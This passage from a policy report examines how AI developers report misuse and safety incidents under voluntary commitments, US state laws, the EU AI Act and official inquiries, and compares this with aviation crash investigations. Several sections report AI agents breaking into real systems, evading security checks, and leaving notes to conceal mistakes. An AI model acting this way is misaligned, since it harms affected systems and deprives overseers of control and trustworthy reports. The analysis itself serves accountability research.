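None of these is a case of a company refusing to report an incident it had promised to report. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because hardly any of the promises are specific enough to break in that way. Outsiders can't easily show that a developer has broken a promise to share information "as appropriate". Companies have contributed almost nothing to the AI Incident Database, which suggests that they rarely report incidents when they haven't promised to.

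### A standard report

One proposal is to agree on what an incident report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies report in stages, starting with what they can reasonably know and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. They would also ask about particular kinds of cause, such as data, the model or how people used it, and not only the "likely cause".

Norvane's first report might give the number of letters and victims, and name its recent post-training as a suspected cause. A second report could add the fall in refusals on its fraud test, and a final one the result of retraining. Reporting in stages partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because a company has rarely finished looking for the cause when the first report is due and can add its findings later. But Sidhu and colleagues leave the full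 analysis of causes to later reports, "if necessary". Unless somebody other than the company decides when it is necessary, many reports might stop at the first stage.

The Forum also objects that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary sharing. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology instead want mandatory reports on all incidents and near misses. Some harms look insignificant one at a time and become serious only in aggregate, which is a good argument for collecting small cases too. For example, an authority that received a thousand reports of scam letters in the month after an update might find that refusals had become weaker, though it could learn little from a single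 letter.

Any of these forms would be more useful for explaining misuse if it included a question about whether the developer had changed its post-training before the incident and what its tests showed before and after.

### Disclosure tables

Companies could also publish some facts regularly, before anything goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues have drafted a table for models that developers use internally. It includes the company's safety measures, how the company has tried to defeat them, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. A similar table for public models could show how often each version refuses harmful requests. After a misuse case, outsiders could then check whether the version involved refused such requests less often than earlier versions.

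Running the tests takes time and computing power, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company update its results after each major change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They propose summaries and confidential sharing to address concerns about secrecy, but admit that these don't remove the risk to a company's reputation if the answers look bad. For misuse, this risk may be the main obstacle, since a reporter would look for a rising rate of harmful answers.

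### Protecting outsiders who report flaws

Outsiders could find some problems that developers miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. These incidents were service failures, so the share could be quite different for misuse.

A researcher who tests whether a model will write fraud letters may be breaking the developer's rules and could lose her account or face a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend "safe harbours" for outside evaluators who test models in good faith, and protection for whistleblowers inside the companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer, already has a disclosure policy that protects legitimate research.

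A fraudster could claim to be a researcher, so a developer could limit the protection to people who report a flaw privately and promptly and don't use it against anyone. This would exclude most criminals, though the developer would still have to judge some difficult cases. Even with this protection, outsiders could show that Norvane's new model writes letters that its old one refused to write, but only someone at Norvane could tell them about the raters.

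### The commitments compared

The answers for the five company frameworks follow the survey by Sidhu and colleagues.

| Commitment | Does it cover misuse? | Who is told? | Must causes be given? | Must training be described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes, mainly as a risk to test for | The public, about each major model; governments and other companies, about risks | No | No |
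| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, for severe risks | The public, with exceptions; governments in more detail | No | No |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Yes | The public, through the OECD | No, only procedures | Not for an incident |
| OECD common form, February 2025 | Yes | Whoever collects the reports | Only how the AI system relates to the incident | No, optional |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Yes, mainly weapons and cyberattacks | Other members | No | No, but members may share it |
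| OpenAI's framework | Yes | Mainly OpenAI itself | No | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Mainly Anthropic itself | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Mainly Google itself | No | No |
| Meta's framework | Yes, mainly before release | Unclear | No | No |
| xAI's framework | Yes, mainly weapons and cyberterrorism | Mainly xAI itself | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Partly, through monitoring for dangerous capabilities | The internal team, the auditor and a board committee | No, but the company must fix problems | No |
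| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Probably | The evaluators; the public only if they may publish | Depends on their remit | Depends on their remit |

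## What laws and official inquiries require

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law can set a deadline and let a government fine a company that misses it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents. The three American laws don't require developers to report an incident's cause. The European rules do, at least for companies that follow an official code, but the explanation goes to officials rather than the public.

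### Which incidents California covers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

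1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

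The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion "with no meaningful human oversight".

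The law's wording on human oversight excludes a lot of misuse. If a gang used a model to steal $2 billion, the theft might qualify if the model worked alone, but apparently not if the gang supervised it throughout. Except where weapons are involved, the law is therefore better suited to malfunctions and to crimes that a model carries out unsupervised. Norvane, the invented company, would have nothing to report, because the fraud had eleven victims and a man asked the model for every letter.

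### What California receives and who may read it

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident", and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. None of them requires the company to explain why the model behaved as it did. A company could complete the form with an answer that would rate level 1 on the disclosure scale. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. The codified text published by Counsel Stack has the same four items.

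The public can't request these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and governor. It will be anonymous and combine incidents, so readers are unlikely to learn which model was involved or how its developer trained it.

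A developer's explanation of an incident can change, which is a reasonable argument for leaving causes out of a first report. It is also an argument for requiring a second report, which SB 53 doesn't do. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two Georgetown University researchers of recent incidents, describes how Anthropic changed its explanation of why Claude models had broken into real systems. In July the company mostly blamed the test setup, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this. If a cause had been required within 15 days, the report would have contained the July explanation.

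The deadline also depends on when a company "discovers" an incident. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' activity logs will take months, and it may have nothing to report until it has reviewed them.

Other parts of SB 53 could help outsiders a little. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. If they remove anything from these documents to protect secrets, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. OpenAI gave METR a reason when it withheld training context from the Hugging Face investigation, but SB 53's redaction rule doesn't apply to reports that companies publish voluntarily.

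The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Someone at Norvane who knew about the instruction to raters might not have that responsibility, and fraud on this scale isn't a catastrophic danger.

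Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. The fine won't do much to deter a company that expects to lose much more in lawsuits if it explains how its model was trained. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

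### What New York and Illinois add

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four kinds of incident and the same four items. The main difference is a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't delay it by waiting until it is certain. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must produce a yearly summary from 2028. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

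One provision of New York's law could eventually lead developers to explain how a misused model was trained. The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could ask for a cause, or for test results from before and after the last change to post-training. But the law doesn't oblige it to, and any such rule would probably apply to the same narrow group of incidents. The law also explicitly leaves a large developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

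Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), making Illinois the third state with such a law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the other two. Developers again have 72 hours to report, but must report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. The first yearly summary is due by January 2029.

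Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks and the law's other transparency rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor might notice that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. But the auditor doesn't have to investigate incidents, and a company could follow its framework and still train its model to comply too readily with fraudsters.

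### The European Union's duty to give a cause

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on incidents. One, Article 73, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must investigate serious incidents and report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, so this protection of evidence rarely applies to the cases discussed here.

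Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and does not exclude misuse.

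The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. A company can follow it to show that it complies with the law, but one that doesn't must still meet Article 55 in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign.

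Under the Code, a company must send its first report within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

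The final Code requires a root cause analysis, which identifies the factors without which an incident would not have happened. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any failure of the company's protections. The Code doesn't list training among these factors, but it can certainly be one. Norvane might write that a fraudster's wording got past its filter and consider the analysis complete, but an official who knew to ask about recent changes in post-training could object.

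The AI Office could check such an answer against the developer's technical documentation, which must cover how it trained the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers must keep this documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules could give officials a level 5 answer, but officials must keep trade secrets confidential, and no rule requires them to publish the root cause analysis.

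| Law | Deadline for the first report | Must the developer give a cause? | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | No, but the state may consider further requirements | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2028 |
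| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | No | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Anonymous yearly summaries by 2029, redacted audits |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing automatically |

The 24-hour reports in the table go to a suitable public authority, which may be a different one from the office listed.

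### Summaries of training data

Some laws require developers to tell the public about training, but only about the data. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* summarises an existing duty, set by another law, AB 2013, to post documentation of the data used to train a generative AI system before offering it to Californians. The documentation must include a high-level summary of where the data came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

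AB 2013 counts fine-tuning as training, so Norvane might have to mention that it used ratings from its own staff. It could mention this in one line without saying what it had told them to rate poorly. Even a complete list of datasets wouldn't show which one, if any, had contributed to a harmful answer.

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute matters for openness about data, but a final victory for California wouldn't oblige xAI to explain an incident.

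The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the Commission's template, developers list their main sources, including the most heavily used websites, and describe the measures they took to remove illegal content. If a model has produced sexual images of children, that description could show whether the developer claims to have filtered such images from the training data, though not whether the filter worked. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

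### Three cases under these laws

GTG-20006, the espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and other targets, probably didn't trigger a report under any of the three state laws. Anthropic described no deaths or injuries, people ran the operation, and the losses would also have to exceed $1 billion. It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act required a report. A cyberattack counts as a serious incident only if it caused one of the harms in the Act's definition, and many of the known victims were outside the EU. The hacker who used stolen keys to attack European parties and media more plausibly caused a serious incident, particularly if he exposed personal data. If he did cause one, Anthropic would owe the AI Office a root cause analysis, but the public would still have only the threat report.

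The sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok don't meet the American definitions either, regardless of how many women they harmed. Another US law, the Take It Down Act, gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the victim, but doesn't require the developer to explain how it trained the model. In Europe, the images might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. If they did, and if the model that made them counts as having systemic risk, xAI would have 15 days to report. It isn't certain that a separate image generator would count. The public could read the summary of training data to see whether xAI said it had removed illegal content, but wouldn't learn why Grok had followed a request to undress a particular woman.

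Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold, although it looks like the kind of event these laws should cover. No deaths or injuries are known, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The best argument for reporting it would have been deception, since the agents evaded automated security checks at OpenAI as well as at Hugging Face. The exception for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to make models deceive their developer. That argument would still require showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

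The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a different gap in the EU's rules, which is that the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, so the AI Office might be able to ask questions, but OpenAI could reply that the version being tested lacked the product's protections. Either way, the public explanation of the training came from a report that OpenAI chose to write.

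These gaps extend beyond one incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules, and found that nearly all of them appear to fall outside SB 53. They include cases of agents writing notes that told their later selves to conceal mistakes, which OpenAI tentatively attributes to rewards for deceptive answers. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who are criminologists, caution that it would take a separate legal analysis to decide whether a given incident meets the legal thresholds. They also excluded misuse directed by people, and could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed. Their finding therefore doesn't directly apply to misuse, but SB 53 is unlikely to cover ordinary misuse any better, given the requirement that a model act without human oversight.

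A narrow law can still be well designed. If California received a report about every scam letter, its staff might miss the one about a biological weapon. But the state's law covers little between trivial events and catastrophes. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have accepted an earlier, stricter bill. In August, even OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

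### What official inquiries can demand

Investigators can ask about an incident without first showing that it meets a legal definition. In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. A letter from a senator is only a request, but a Senate committee can issue a subpoena, and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. A committee can also publish what it receives, even if the company considers it a trade secret. No training records from Hawley's investigation appear to be public so far. Lawmakers often care more about a public hearing than a technical finding, and only an unusually well-prepared senator would ask detailed questions about training, such as which rewards a company changed and when.

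The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is better equipped for that. It can demand documents and sworn answers, and can order companies to supply information for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. Later in September, an FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*.

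The FTC generally has to keep what it collects during an investigation confidential. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page list of demands that included questions about the company's training data and how it trained and corrected its models. *The Washington Post* obtained and published the list, but the public hasn't seen OpenAI's answers. They could still become public if the FTC sues, or if it publishes a report or settlement that describes them.

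State attorneys general are also collecting evidence. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. Preserving documents doesn't make them public, but it may matter a lot later, because explaining how a model was trained requires old checkpoints and records of decisions that a company might otherwise delete.

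A parliamentary hearing in Australia produced a clearer answer than any of these investigations has so far. In September 2024 a senator asked Meta's privacy director whether the company had taken every public Facebook and Instagram post since 2007 to train AI. She first disputed this, then agreed it was correct. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, although this is difficult to enforce against people abroad. The law also largely prevents courts from using testimony to a committee against the witness, which removes one reason a company's lawyers would normally give for not answering.

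Still, the hearing wasn't about misuse, and she was answering a simple question about data. A director can say on the spot whether the company used particular posts. But researchers might need weeks to work out why a model helped a particular man, so a witness asked about that can honestly promise to reply in writing. A committee that wants an answer would do better to send its questions in advance and ask for the test results of each version of the model.

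In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. Later that month it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. That law lets the Commission request information, inspect offices and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In its announcement, the Commission addressed whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform, but didn't explain how xAI had trained the model. To investigate training, the Commission could use its power under the AI Act to request a developer's technical documentation.

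Government testers can publish findings without waiting for the company. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The public can therefore see how often such actions occurred, which developers' accounts of single incidents usually don't show. The institute ran the tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products. It also didn't study the training that led the models to act this way.

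### What aviation does differently

After a serious plane crash, an official body independent of the airline and the manufacturer investigates and publishes the causes. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under international rules, the purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country leading the investigation should publish a final report within a year if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash.

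The investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 shows that such a report can list several causes. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A year later, Indonesian investigators published nine contributing factors, including a flight control system that relied on a single sensor, an incorrectly calibrated replacement sensor, and problems in how the crew handled the emergency. They listed Boeing's design decision even though other people had also made mistakes. A similar report on Norvane could name the fraudster, the filter and the instruction to raters as contributing factors.

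In aviation, too, explaining an accident can expose a company to lawsuits. American law doesn't allow the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report on an accident's causes to be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though victims can generally use the facts its investigators collected. The manufacturer contributes expertise to the investigation but doesn't decide what goes in the report. The NTSB can also protect sensitive material. For example, it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit voice recording but doesn't release the recording. An AI investigator could similarly describe the relevant parts of a reward design without releasing the design itself.

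Air crashes can be the subject of a safety investigation even when they are crimes rather than accidents. In the United States, the FBI can take over from the NTSB if a crash appears to be a deliberate criminal act, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But when a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps in 2015, killing 150 people including himself, France's accident investigators published a report within a year, alongside the criminal case. They attributed the crash to the co-pilot's deliberate act, and also examined why nobody had told the airline about his mental illness, including the unclear rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. When someone misuses a model to commit a crime, it would be just as reasonable to ask why the model helped while the police deal with the criminal.

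The comparison is weaker in other ways, because crashes are rare and impossible to hide, while misuse is common and often known only to the developer. A public body couldn't investigate every scam letter, so it would need a threshold, preferably one lower than California's. It would also need a way to find out about cases that companies don't announce.

The evidence also differs from that in an air crash investigation. Investigators can collect an aircraft's wreckage and read its flight recorders, which regulators require airlines to install. Nobody requires AI developers to keep a comparable record of training, and the weights, data and old checkpoints are on the company's own computers. Engineers can usually test why a part broke, but testing why a model complied with a harmful request may mean retraining it, and even then an honest report might have to give a probability instead of a definite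 cause.

The work of Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, shows how much an investigator's legal powers would matter. Using public records from a website-scanning service, Transluce found agents probing data providers as early as March 2026, two months before the earliest activity OpenAI had reported. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote its conclusion that the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove," learning from one training run to the next. A public investigator with the NTSB's power to demand records could have required OpenAI to hand over the logs of those runs and tried to find out whether such learning had occurred.
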